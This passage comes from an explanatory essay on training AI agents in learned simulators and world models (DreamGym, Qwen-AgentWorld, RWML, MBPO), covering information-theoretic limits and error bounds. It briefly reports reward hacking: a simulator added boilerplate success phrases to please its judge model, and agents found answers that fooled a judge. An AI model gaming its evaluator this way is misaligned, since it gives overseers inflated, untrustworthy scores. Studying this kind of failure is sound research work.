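- It writes out its reasoning before it writes the page. To teach it this, the researchers had a stronger language model explain why each recorded action led to the result it did, then trained the simulator to produce both the explanation and the result.

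At the end of the task, the simulator gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Removing the simulator's reasoning cut the agent's success rate on WebShop from 63.9 to 55.8 per cent, and removing the replay buffer cut it to 59.2. The buffer starts with real records, but DreamGym keeps adding simulated ones, so the simulator draws more and more on its own output.

The simulator also invents new tasks by varying old ones. To choose which tasks to vary, it has the agent attempt each task n times and computes the variance of the rewards,

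V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average. If the agent succeeds in four of eight attempts, V is 0.25, the highest possible value. With one success it is 0.11, and with none or eight it is 0.

Tasks with mixed success are useful because of how the agent learns. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt an advantage of

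(rᵢ − r̄) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. With two successes in eight, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing. But a task also scores highly when the simulator judges it inconsistently. If the simulator awarded success by tossing a coin, the task would look ideal. Chen and colleagues limit the share of invented tasks in each round, which keeps most of the original mix but doesn't remove this problem.

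### Simulated practice against real practice

The table gives success rates in per cent for agents trained with GRPO, and for agents that only imitated recorded behaviour.

| Environment | Agent | Imitation, 20,000 real steps | GRPO, 80,000 real steps | GRPO in DreamGym | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0 | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| WebShop | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
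| WebShop | Qwen2.5 7B | 32.9 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| ALFWorld | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.7 | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8 | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| WebArena | Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| WebArena | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

With the Qwen agent, DreamGym beat real training on WebShop by 68.3 to 66.1, but that result is unusual. Chen and colleagues also trained all three agents with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic. Across both algorithms, DreamGym did worse than real training in ten of the twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. The average gap was 1.7 points on WebShop and 5.6 on ALFWorld. The researchers describe the two as "on par", which is fair for WebShop but generous for ALFWorld, where GRPO in the simulator did no better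 than imitating 20,000 real steps.

On WebArena, DreamGym scored higher in all six comparisons. The test has only 165 tasks, so the Qwen agent's score of 12.7 per cent means it solved 21, compared with 10 after real training. Real training was also severely handicapped because the researchers could run only four servers, some attempts failed to execute, and WebArena's checker misjudged some results. The comparison is good evidence that a simulator is worth having when the real environment is this awkward to train in, but not that agents learn more from simulated steps than from real ones.

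The paper's text reports success rates above 30 per cent on WebArena for all agents trained purely in DreamGym, but the highest figure in its results table is 14.5. The abstract claims an improvement of over 30 per cent, which fits the table if it means a relative gain, so the researchers may have mistakenly reported that gain as a success rate. The success-rate claim remained in the version that Chen and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

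Chen and colleagues also list the purely simulated agents as using no real data, but the simulator itself was trained on 3,600 recorded trajectories from WebShop, 5,200 from ALFWorld and 4,800 from WebArena. At about ten steps each, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps for each environment, or roughly half the 80,000 used in real training. Some recordings came from human demonstrations and others from the best agents on WebArena's public leaderboard, so the simulator learned from much more skilled behavior than that of the agents it trained. With only 10,000 recorded steps from WebShop, the simulator still produced agents that succeeded more than half the time.

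The last column of the table gives the strongest evidence for the method. Agents that practised in DreamGym and then took 5,000 real steps scored higher than agents trained only in the real environment in nine of the twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. They scored slightly lower in the other three, although the paper claims a consistent advantage. Averaged over all twelve, their lead was 3.7 points. They also needed fewer real steps, even when the simulator's training data is counted.

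Chen and colleagues also prove that simulated training must improve the agent in the real environment if the simulated gain is larger than two penalties. One grows with how far the training moves the policy. The other is for the simulator's errors:

2 [ ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² ]

ε_R is the largest error in any reward, ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, and R_max is the largest reward for one step. If the rewards are perfect, ε_P is 0.01, R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, the penalty is 396, but an agent that earned the maximum reward at every step would collect only 100. A simulator that is off by one percentage point can therefore make the guarantee worthless, so the evidence for DreamGym comes from the experiments.

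### Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen team at Alibaba built simulators on a much larger scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), using more than 10 million records of real interactions. One model imitates seven kinds of environment: web search, command-line terminals, software projects, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers, and tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services. It describes phone, browser and desktop screens in text.

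Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next observation in the records and also trains on texts about subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. It learns nothing from many observations because the tool just repeats its input, so the team counts only 5 per cent of the words in such turns towards the loss. In the second stage, the model learns from 7,094 examples to reason before it predicts. Predicting a terminal's output can take a long chain of reasoning. In one case, the model has to work out that because Node.js is missing, a server never started, so a request to it returns nothing and the program waiting for the reply fails with a specific error message.

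The third stage is reinforcement learning on 92,308 examples. A language model judges each prediction on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and programs that check for exact answers supply a tenth of the reward. During this stage the simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its score without making them any more accurate. The team reduced the problem with the exact checks and stricter rules for the judge.

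To measure accuracy, the team built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 predictions, each paired with the real observation. GPT-5.2 scores each prediction against the real observation on the same five criteria, and the team converts the average to a 0–100 scale.

| Simulator | Tools (MCP) | Search | Terminal | Software | All seven environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
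| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, the same model before this training | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |

The lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point, and part of it may come from the team having trained its simulator on the five criteria that the benchmark uses. The other models had no such training. The gain over the untrained Qwen model is larger, but the training on those criteria may explain part of that too. When the team ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal data alone, scores also rose by 5.0 points on tools, 11.5 on software and 11.8 on search. The team takes this as a sign that the model learned how environments work in general. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so part of them may come from learning what kind of answer the judge scores highly.

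### Training in Qwen's simulations

A better test of a simulator is whether agents trained in it improve elsewhere. The Qwen team tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for everyday jobs such as scheduling and sorting email. The simulator's training data did not include OpenClaw. From a small number of real records, the team generated 4,000 simulated tasks, each with its own files, accounts and installed programs. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen agent on these tasks and then gave it two tests.

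| Simulator used for practice | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, scored 50.8 on AgentWorldBench, about eight points below Qwen-AgentWorld, and practising with it helped agents very little. Two simulators are too few to establish how usefulness depends on accuracy, but the result suggests that a capable general model is not necessarily a good training environment.

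Practice in Qwen-AgentWorld didn't always help either. Agents that learned to use MCP tools in its unguided simulations were scored on two tests of tool use. Their score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on Tool Decathlon and rose from 21.5 to 24.6 on MCPMark. When the team gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, the scores rose to 36.1 on Tool Decathlon and 33.8 on MCPMark.

These instructions had three parts. The first was an initial state, which listed the available tools and the server's setup. The second summarized what the agent couldn't see at the start, such as the contents of a database or who had permission to change it. The third specified how the simulator should make the task harder, for example by occasionally returning an error, splitting a result over several pages or letting part of a batch job fail.

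The Qwen team says the main bottleneck is the initial state. Suppose an agent has to find last month's invoice and lists the files in a folder. If nobody has specified the folder's contents, the simulator has to make them up. It may leave out the invoice, or give it a name the checker doesn't accept, and the agent then loses reward for doing the right thing. The experiment can't separate the effect of specifying the initial state from that of the added difficulties, because the guided agents got both at once. They may have learned more from the harder tasks, or the simulator may have made fewer mistakes.

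### Invented worlds

For web search, the team had the simulator imitate the web in 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. One contains a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but invented phone models. A database query gives the correct answer to each question, so the reward doesn't depend on the simulator's memory.

Inventing the facts solves two problems. An agent that practises on questions about the real world can often answer from memory, without learning to search. It may also come to believe false statements the simulator made up about real things, much as fine-tuning on false documents can teach a model their contents. If a question is about a phone that doesn't exist, the agent can't know the answer in advance, and a false belief about the phone does little harm later.

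The simulator also had instructions to put only part of the answer in its search results, so the agent had to open pages and combine what it found. On WideSearch, a test of 200 tasks that require filling in tables from the real web, the 35-billion-parameter agent's F1 score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 per cent. F1 combines the share of the agent's entries that are right with the share of the right entries that it found. A 397-billion-parameter agent improved from 70.1 to 74.0 per cent.

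The team also trained the smaller agent on a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the live-search agent reached 45.6 per cent, while the agent trained in the invented worlds reached 50.3. Both learned to search less, going from about 5 searches per task to 3.5. The agent in the invented worlds also went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4. The live-search agent went down to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough of the answer.

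The simulator worked better because its designers had decided which habit the agent needed and built it to reward that habit. Shortening a real search engine's results might have taught the same habit. The comparison also stops after 60 steps, so we don't know whether the agent on the live engine would have caught up. The Qwen team reported all these figures itself, as DreamGym's developers did theirs.

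### How accurate does a simulator have to be?

Every model simulated search worse than any other environment, and the best score on it was 37.8 out of 100, yet practice in simulated search gave some of the largest gains. AgentWorldBench penalises a simulator for getting facts about the real web wrong, but those facts don't matter in an invented world. There, the simulator only has to agree with its database, return results that fit the query and behave as a search engine does. Similarly, the forager can learn to search systematically in her friend's imaginary wood as long as its paths stay in the same place, but to learn where the bridge is, she needs an accurate description of her own wood.

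Chen and colleagues likewise argue that DreamGym doesn't need to copy the environment perfectly, as long as it provides varied and informative experience in which actions have the right consequences. This would explain why training in DreamGym came close to matching training in the real environment on WebShop. ALFWorld may be harder to imitate because the simulator has to keep track of every object in a house. If it mistakenly changes a mug's location, the agent can't find the mug where it last saw it.

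*From Word to World* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with text-based environments. With enough suitable training data, language models kept a consistent picture of the environment over long interactions and helped agents learn. The benefit depended on the environment's complexity and on whether the training data matched the situations the agent would meet and covered the actions it would try.

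A simulator trained only on recordings of experts has few examples of the mistakes that beginners constantly make. If no expert ever tried to put a mug in a closed fridge, the simulator may let the attempt succeed. DreamGym therefore added recordings of agents acting at random. AgentWorldBench only weakly tests how well a simulator handles beginners' mistakes, because the actions in its search, tool, terminal and software tasks all came from Claude models, which make different mistakes from the small agents that train in the simulator.

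### Learning from real outcomes without rewards

Another option is to keep the real environment and have the agent learn from what it observes there, even without a reward. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with recordings of an expert. At each point in a recording, the agent proposes several other actions, tries them in the real environment and records what happens. For instance, if it enters an impossible date on a flight-booking site, it gets an error message.

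The researchers use these outcomes in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the agent learns to predict the outcome of each action and then to imitate the expert. In *self-reflection*, it compares the expert's outcome with its own, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then trains on both the explanation and the expert's action. A typical explanation might be that the red shirt costs $30 but the customer's budget is $20.

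Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments that Zhang and colleagues tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, implicit world modelling raised success on WebShop from 47.3 to 58.6 per cent, and self-reflection raised it to 58.2. When the same model trained on explanations it had written without trying the alternatives, its success fell to 25.0 per cent. In that case it was practising in a prior-knowledge environment, where its explanations could include invented facts because nothing contradicted them.

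These methods avoid a simulator's errors, but they need up to about ten times as many real actions as the expert's recordings contain. The agent also has to try things that may be wrong, which is safe only where mistakes can be undone.

Another group has since re-run the experiment on ALFWorld with the same Qwen2.5 7B model, as a baseline for a method of its own in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026). The benefit of implicit world modelling nearly disappeared:

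| | Imitation | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar settings, original | 78.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| Familiar settings, re-run | 84.9 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| Unfamiliar settings, original | 64.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| Unfamiliar settings, re-run | 77.6 | 78.1 | 82.3 |

The main difference is that plain imitation did much better in the re-run, which left less room for improvement. Self-reflection still helped in unfamiliar settings. So the gains Zhang and colleagues found may depend partly on how well the imitation baseline was trained.

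The group's own method, RWML, drops the expert as well. The agent acts in the real environment, predicts the result of each action and gets a reward for predicting well:

r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

Here ŝ is the predicted text, s is the actual text, and τ is a threshold. E is an existing model that maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors. If the real result is "On the sidetable you see a mug, a pepper shaker, and a tomato", a prediction that lists the same objects in different words should still earn the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning would penalise every word that differed.

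On ALFWorld, the untrained model succeeded in 13.0 per cent of tasks. After RWML it succeeded in 32.6 per cent, although it had never received a reward for completing a task. When it was instead fine-tuned on the exact words of the same data, it succeeded in only 2.8 per cent. Control models rewarded only for correct formatting reached 15.1 per cent, so most of the gain came from learning to predict. After further training by ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards for success, the RWML agent reached 87.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for an agent that had skipped RWML.

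RWML depends on good data. The small Qwen model chose an invalid action 43 per cent of the time, and without a filter to remove easy examples, these failures dominated training and success fell to 2.9 per cent. Using a language model as the judge also worked badly, because the agent sometimes found answers that fooled the judge.

Dyna-Mind, a 2025 method, also has the agent predict results as part of its reasoning. It builds examples of such reasoning from real attempts, then uses the final rewards and the states along the way to improve the agent's predictions and choices.

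The Qwen team tested a similar idea by training the agent itself to predict real, recorded observations, without any practice at completing tasks. This raised the WideSearch score of its 35-billion-parameter agent from 33.4 to 46.2 per cent. The gain of 12.8 points was nearly four fifths of the 16.3 points that the same starting model gained by practising in the simulator's invented worlds.

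## Can imagined experience teach an agent anything new?

Dreamer 4 got better at making iron pickaxes by practising on imagined steps generated by its world model. The world model had learned from recordings that the agent already had, so it is hard to see where the improvement came from.

Information theory makes the puzzle precise. The *mutual information* of two quantities is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let W be a fact about the world, X the data that the agent has collected, and Y the experience it imagines. If Y depends on W only through X, then

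I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

The *data-processing inequality* implies that an agent's imagined experience can't carry more information about the world than the agent's data did, however long the agent computes. Random numbers in the rollouts don't add any, because they are independent of the world.

Suppose the footbridge is equally likely to be up or down, and the forager has one report about it, from a neighbour who is right 90 per cent of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits about the bridge, while a report that was always right would carry 1. If she then imagines a trip based on the report but misremembers it one time in ten, the imagined bridge matches the real one 82 per cent of the time, so the trip carries only 0.32 bits. A listener could work out what the report was from a thousand imagined trips, each with its own chance of a slip, but together the trips would still carry no more than the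 report's 0.53 bits about the bridge.

Synthetic data often improves models. Yet the inequality appears to imply that such data adds nothing to the model and data used to generate it, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

### Counting imagination as evidence

An agent that forgets the inequality can become very sure of something it has barely observed. Suppose it wants to know how often a mountain road is open, and represents its belief as a Beta distribution. In Beta(a, b), a and b work like counts of open and closed trips, including whatever the agent assumed at the start. The mean is a/(a + b), and the standard deviation is

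√( ab / [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)] )

The agent starts with the belief Beta(1, 4). It then imagines 100 trips, and because its model follows this belief, the road is open on 20 of them. If the agent counts these trips as observations, its belief becomes Beta(21, 84).

| | Before imagining | After counting 100 imagined trips |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Mean after one real trip finds the road open | 0.33 | 0.21 |
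| Real open trips in a row that bring the mean to 0.5 | 3 | 63 |

The agent's best guess hasn't changed, but real evidence now hardly affects it. The mean can also drift by chance. If the model had happened to make the road open on 28 of the 100 trips, the mean would have risen to 0.28 even though no one had checked the road. This kind of drift contributes to model collapse, in which models degrade as they train on their own output.

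Dyna uses imagined steps to update only its action values, Q, which avoids the mistake of training the model on its own output. DreamGym is less strict, since its replay buffer mixes simulated steps with real ones.

### Working out what the data implies

The inequality is correct, but it describes what an agent with unlimited computing time could extract from its data. In the corridor, three real steps gave the agent enough data to work out the value of every cell, but it didn't have those values until it did the updates.

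The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and reached superhuman strength. The rules determine the best move in every position, so self-play gave AlphaZero no facts beyond what the rules imply. It used thousands of hours of processor time to turn those rules into skill.

People learn this way too. Suppose three interlocking gears sit in a row and the left one turns clockwise. To find out which way the right one turns, most people picture the gears moving and see that it also turns clockwise. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) uses this as an example of *learning by thinking*, which is learning without new input from outside. Lombrozo argues that the knowledge was already in the mind, but in a form that other mental processes couldn't use. Similarly, it is easier to tell whether a number is odd after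 converting it from Roman to Arabic numerals.

A learner with unlimited resources would immediately work out every consequence of an observation. People and machines can't do that, and they don't know which consequences they will need, so Lombrozo expects them to do much of their thinking when a question comes up. She cites reinforcement learning from a model as an example in machines.

Thinking can also expose contradictions. In one experiment she describes, some thought experiments prompted people to reason about motion as Newton did, while others prompted a common misconception. Many participants gave conflicting answers, and afterwards they were less likely to endorse the misconception. Likewise, the forager may know that the bridge is down and still plan to pick berries on the far bank, and notice the conflict only when she imagines the walk. But thinking doesn't guarantee truth. If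 somebody had given AlphaZero a wrong rule for how knights move, self-play would have made it an expert at a version of chess with that rule.

### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Some researchers have tried to define information so that computation can increase it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper proposes a measure that accounts for the reader's computational limits, so decryption increases it. The paper says this invalidates the data-processing inequality, but that goes too far, because the inequality still holds for mutual information and the new measure is a different quantity.

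Finzi and colleagues separate what a limited learner can learn from what will always look random to it. Among all programs that can predict the data X within a time limit T, they take the program P that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that the learner can extract. The second term measures the randomness that remains.

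A test of the idea used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps.

- Rule 15 produces a repetitive pattern. The models soon predicted it perfectly and had little to learn.
- Rule 30 produces rows that looked random to the models, and they made no progress.
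- Rule 54 produces patterns that are complicated but partly predictable. The models kept improving as they trained, and the measured epiplexity was high.

The three rules are about equally short and take the same computation to run, so the amount of computation used to generate imagined data doesn't determine how much an agent can learn from it. By this measure, practice is worthwhile as long as the agent is still finding structure in what it imagines. An agent can learn all the structure in a three-cell corridor almost at once, whereas people have been finding more in chess for centuries.

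However, epiplexity doesn't depend on whether the data is true, so a detailed map of an imaginary wood could score as highly as a map of a real one. It also doesn't depend on whether the structure in the data helps with a particular task, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge.

Language models can also get more out of the information they already contain. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) had models write up to 50 answers to a question and keep the one to which they gave the highest probability. This was often more accurate than the usual shortcut of choosing the most likely next word at each step. Suppose a model starts an answer with "A" 60 per cent of the time and with "B" 40 per cent of the time. "A" can continue in six equally likely ways, so each full answer has a probability of 10 per cent. "B" can continue in only one way, so its full answer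 has a probability of 40 per cent. The shortcut starts with "A" and misses the more probable answer. Comparing whole answers finds that answer, and the model can then train on it. The researchers describe the gain as computational because the model receives no outside feedback. Simple versions of the method work only if the model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

### Replaying the past or imagining something else

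An agent can also reuse its data without a world model. In *experience replay*, it stores its real steps and trains on them repeatedly. Replay would have worked just as well in the corridor, because Dyna's table only returns copies of steps the agent has taken.

If an agent has already tried an action in some state, a learned model can at best predict the outcome the agent has already recorded, and an imperfect model will sometimes get it wrong. For this reason, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, expected replay to match or beat a learned model that starts from stored states.

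They tested this on 26 Atari games against SimPLe, an agent that trained its policy only on steps from a learned model. Each agent had about 100,000 real steps per game, or two hours of play. Their replay agent, a version of an existing system called Rainbow DQN, matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25 per cent ahead by 100,000. It beat SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games and trained on 3.2 million replayed steps, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones. Rainbow did worse with its original settings, which its developers had chosen for 50 million steps of play, so the comparison depends heavily on tuning.

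van Hasselt and colleagues named two uses for which a learned model should be better than replay. One is decision-time planning, since the agent has probably never stored the exact state it is in. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent walks there and discovers the mistake. The other is planning backward, where the model predicts which state and action could have led to a known state. A bad backward prediction changes the value of an imaginary state, while a bad forward prediction changes the value of a real one. In a small grid of four rooms, agents that planned backward learned faster than agents that planned forward.

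Their argument leaves out actions that the agent has never tried. In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) examined such actions using nine-cell mazes. All agents had every possible step from one-wall mazes, and some also had steps from two-wall mazes. They then checked whether most of 30 training runs led to the right choice in every cell of a two-wall maze.

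| Real steps from the two-wall mazes | Replay | Model, 1 imagined step at a time | Model, 10 imagined steps at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Only those on the path to the goal | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Only those from the farthest cell | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| None | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The model had learned from the one-wall mazes that walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is. This is also true in two-wall mazes, so the model could predict steps there that the agent had never taken. In the last row, the model was never used to predict steps in two-wall mazes, because every imagined step began from a stored state and no stored state came from a two-wall maze.

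Young and colleagues also proved a version of this result for worlds without chance events. Ruling out models that contradict the data, then computing values from the remaining models, never leaves more possible value functions than testing value functions directly, and sometimes leaves fewer. If the model is only a table, the two methods leave the same set, so the model has no advantage over replay. In an open grid where each location had its own code and nothing learned about one location applied to others, the learned model did worse than replay as the grid grew.

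The model's extra predictions don't violate the data-processing inequality, because they came from the data combined with an assumption that walls behave the same everywhere. The network happened to be biased toward that assumption. If some walls had been doors, the same assumption would have produced false experience.

False experience can occasionally help. In another test, the agent had nine actions and got a reward only for doing all of them in one particular order, which random play achieves about once in 387 million attempts. The learned models wrongly predicted some reward for getting close, so the agent could improve gradually. Some agents trained in these models did better than agents trained in a perfect copy of the environment.

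Later results are mixed. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found that Dyna-style methods do well on one popular set of simulated control tasks, but that adding imagined rollouts made agents significantly worse on most tasks in a similar set with the same physics engine. In *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (2025), agents with imagined rollouts learned faster than one without, but all ended with nearly the same reward. We would expect this if imagination mostly reduces the number of real steps an agent needs.

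World models have improved greatly since SimPLe. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110.4 per cent of human performance on the 26 Atari games, using one model for all of them. But it mainly compares its agent with another world-model agent, so the result doesn't show whether replay would do as well. Replay agents have improved too, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) notes that one of the strongest, BBF, consistently does better when it trains more often on each real step.

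### Simulators that learned from other people's writing

The data-processing inequality requires the imagined experience to depend on the world only through the agent's own data. A simulator built on a language model doesn't meet this condition, because the model learned from a huge amount of text before anyone used it as a simulator. If T is that text, the inequality becomes

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X, T; W)

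and the right-hand side can be much larger than I(X; W). An agent that has never used an airline's website could learn from a simulated one that the name on a ticket must match the passport. The simulator can predict this because many people have written about it.

Practice in such a simulator can therefore teach an agent new facts about the world, but those facts come from other people. Lombrozo counts testimony as learning from observation because the information comes from outside the learner. By the same reasoning, a pretrained simulator's output is partly communicated data, and the agent has to decide how far to trust it. Huang and colleagues note that language models inherit the shortcomings of their training data. An agent that practises in a simulator built on a language model can pick up those shortcomings too.

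Dreamer 4 also learned from other people, but the game produced every frame of their recordings. Text contains what somebody believed or wanted others to believe, so it may be wrong or out of date. Qwen's invented worlds avoid much of this problem.

An agent should weigh imagined experience by the same rules as testimony. Suppose it considers a shop equally likely to refund cancelled orders at once or after a week. Its simulator is right about such things 80 per cent of the time and always gives the same answer about this shop. If the agent simulates one cancellation and gets an immediate refund, it should be 80 per cent sure that the shop refunds at once. It should be no surer after 500 simulations with the same result. A second simulator trained on the same web pages may add little.

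A simulated page also has no source. The pumping station's operator has a track record and perhaps a motive, and the agent can take both into account. A simulator combines the work of many writers into a single prediction, so the agent can't give a manufacturer's manual more weight than a rumour. The agent can still spot-check the simulator in the real environment, where one cancellation would answer the question about refunds.

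## How does imagined experience go wrong?

A forager who plans a trip by imagining it can mislead herself even if nobody has tampered with her map. One mistake early in the imagined walk puts every later step in the wrong place. She may also prefer a route because an error in the map makes it look better than it is, or set out for a clearing that doesn't exist. AI agents that learn from imagined experience have the same problems, and researchers have found partial remedies.

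### Small errors add up

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A 20-step rollout is entirely correct with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The model bases each prediction on its previous one, so after a mistake, its later predictions start from a state the agent would not be in.

The *simulation lemma* limits how much damage this can do. Let V be the discounted reward that a policy earns in the real environment, and V̂ the reward it earns in the model. Assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R. Let ε_T be the largest total variation distance between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, which is the biggest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Then

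|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (1 − γ)²

Versions of the lemma differ by constant factors. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) has an extra ½ in the last term because it sums all the differences in probability, which gives twice the total variation distance. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses total variation but proves a looser bound, with a 2 in the last term, as in DreamGym's guarantee.

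The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is the most reward a policy can earn. At γ = 0.99 it is 100. A reward error changes the reward by at most ε_R per step, so this factor appears once. A transition error can also happen at any step, but each one can put the agent in a state whose future reward is up to 100 higher or lower than the correct state's. The factor therefore appears twice, giving 100 × 100 = 10,000. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites this squared factor as the reason some methods keep their rollouts under about ten steps.

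With ε_T at 0.01, the lemma allows a gap of 99 out of a possible 100, which is too pessimistic. As *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* explains, the proof assumes that the model can misplace another ε_T of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. But a rollout can leave the true path for the first time only once. If it is still on that path after t steps with probability (1 − ε_T)ᵗ, the gap is at most

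γε_T / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε_T)) ]

This is about 50 in the same example, which is still half of everything the agent could earn.

The damage from a model's errors depends on the environment. If each step multiplies a small gap between two positions by 1.1, an error of one centimetre grows to more than a metre after 50 steps. If each step halves the gap, the total error stays below two centimetres even when the model adds a new centimetre at every step. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound that accounts for this in environments without chance events, but it applies only if γ times the multiplier is below 1.

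An agent that only has to choose between a few options can avoid the problem by predicting the final reward directly, without simulating the intermediate steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares this method with simulating H steps and then judging the result. If each simulated step has an error of ε, the total error can grow to Hε, so 20 steps with an error of 0.05 each are enough to make the simulator's guarantee worthless. The direct predictor's guarantee doesn't depend on H, but its single prediction may be hard to learn, and it produces no sequence of states for training a policy.

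### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). The agent stores its real steps and trains a world model on them. It then picks stored states at random, imagines k steps from each with its current policy, and trains the policy on the results. This lets it learn about all parts of a 1,000-step task from short rollouts.

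The length k is a compromise. An older policy collected the stored states, so short rollouts tell the agent little about where its current policy would lead. Longer ones tell it more but contain more of the model's errors. Janner and colleagues prove that

real score ≥ score with branched rollouts − 2R_max [ γᵏε_π / (1 − γ)² + kε_m / (1 − γ) ]

where ε_π measures how far the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the current policy. (The published version has three terms, but the first two combine into one.)

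At γ = 0.99, the first imagined step lowers the left-hand term by 100ε_π and raises the right-hand term by 100ε_m, so by this bound the model is worth using only if ε_m is smaller than ε_π. If ε_π is 0.10 and ε_m is 0.09, the best number of imagined steps is 11.

The researchers couldn't know ε_m in advance, and their first, cautious estimate of it was always larger than ε_π. Taken literally, that estimate implied that the best k is 0, so the agent shouldn't use a model at all. They then measured how the model's error grew as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data, and they used this to justify short rollouts. The bound is still useless as a guarantee. In the 11-step example, it subtracts almost 2,000 times the maximum one-step reward, while the agent can earn at most 100 times that reward.

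The experiments are better evidence. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, a standard method without a model, did after 3 million. MBPO also updates its policy more often for each real step. To test whether this explained its advantage, the researchers gave SAC the same number of updates on Hopper, a one-legged robot. SAC learned only slightly faster than before, so most of MBPO's advantage came from the imagined data.

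On the Hopper task, the agent learned best when the imagined rollouts grew from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but worked less well, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The policy's scores in the model and in the real environment rose and fell together, though across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real score.

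These results come from one popular set of simulated robots, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's later tests suggest that the gains don't carry over to similar tasks. MBPO also takes a lot of computation. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that MBPO makes 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC. A fixed k also sets the same rollout length for every state, although the model may be accurate in some states and poor in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore adapts the rollouts to where the model is reliable.

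### Agents that exploit the model

Compounding error would happen even if the agent picked its actions at random. *Model exploitation* happens because training favours whatever the model overrates.

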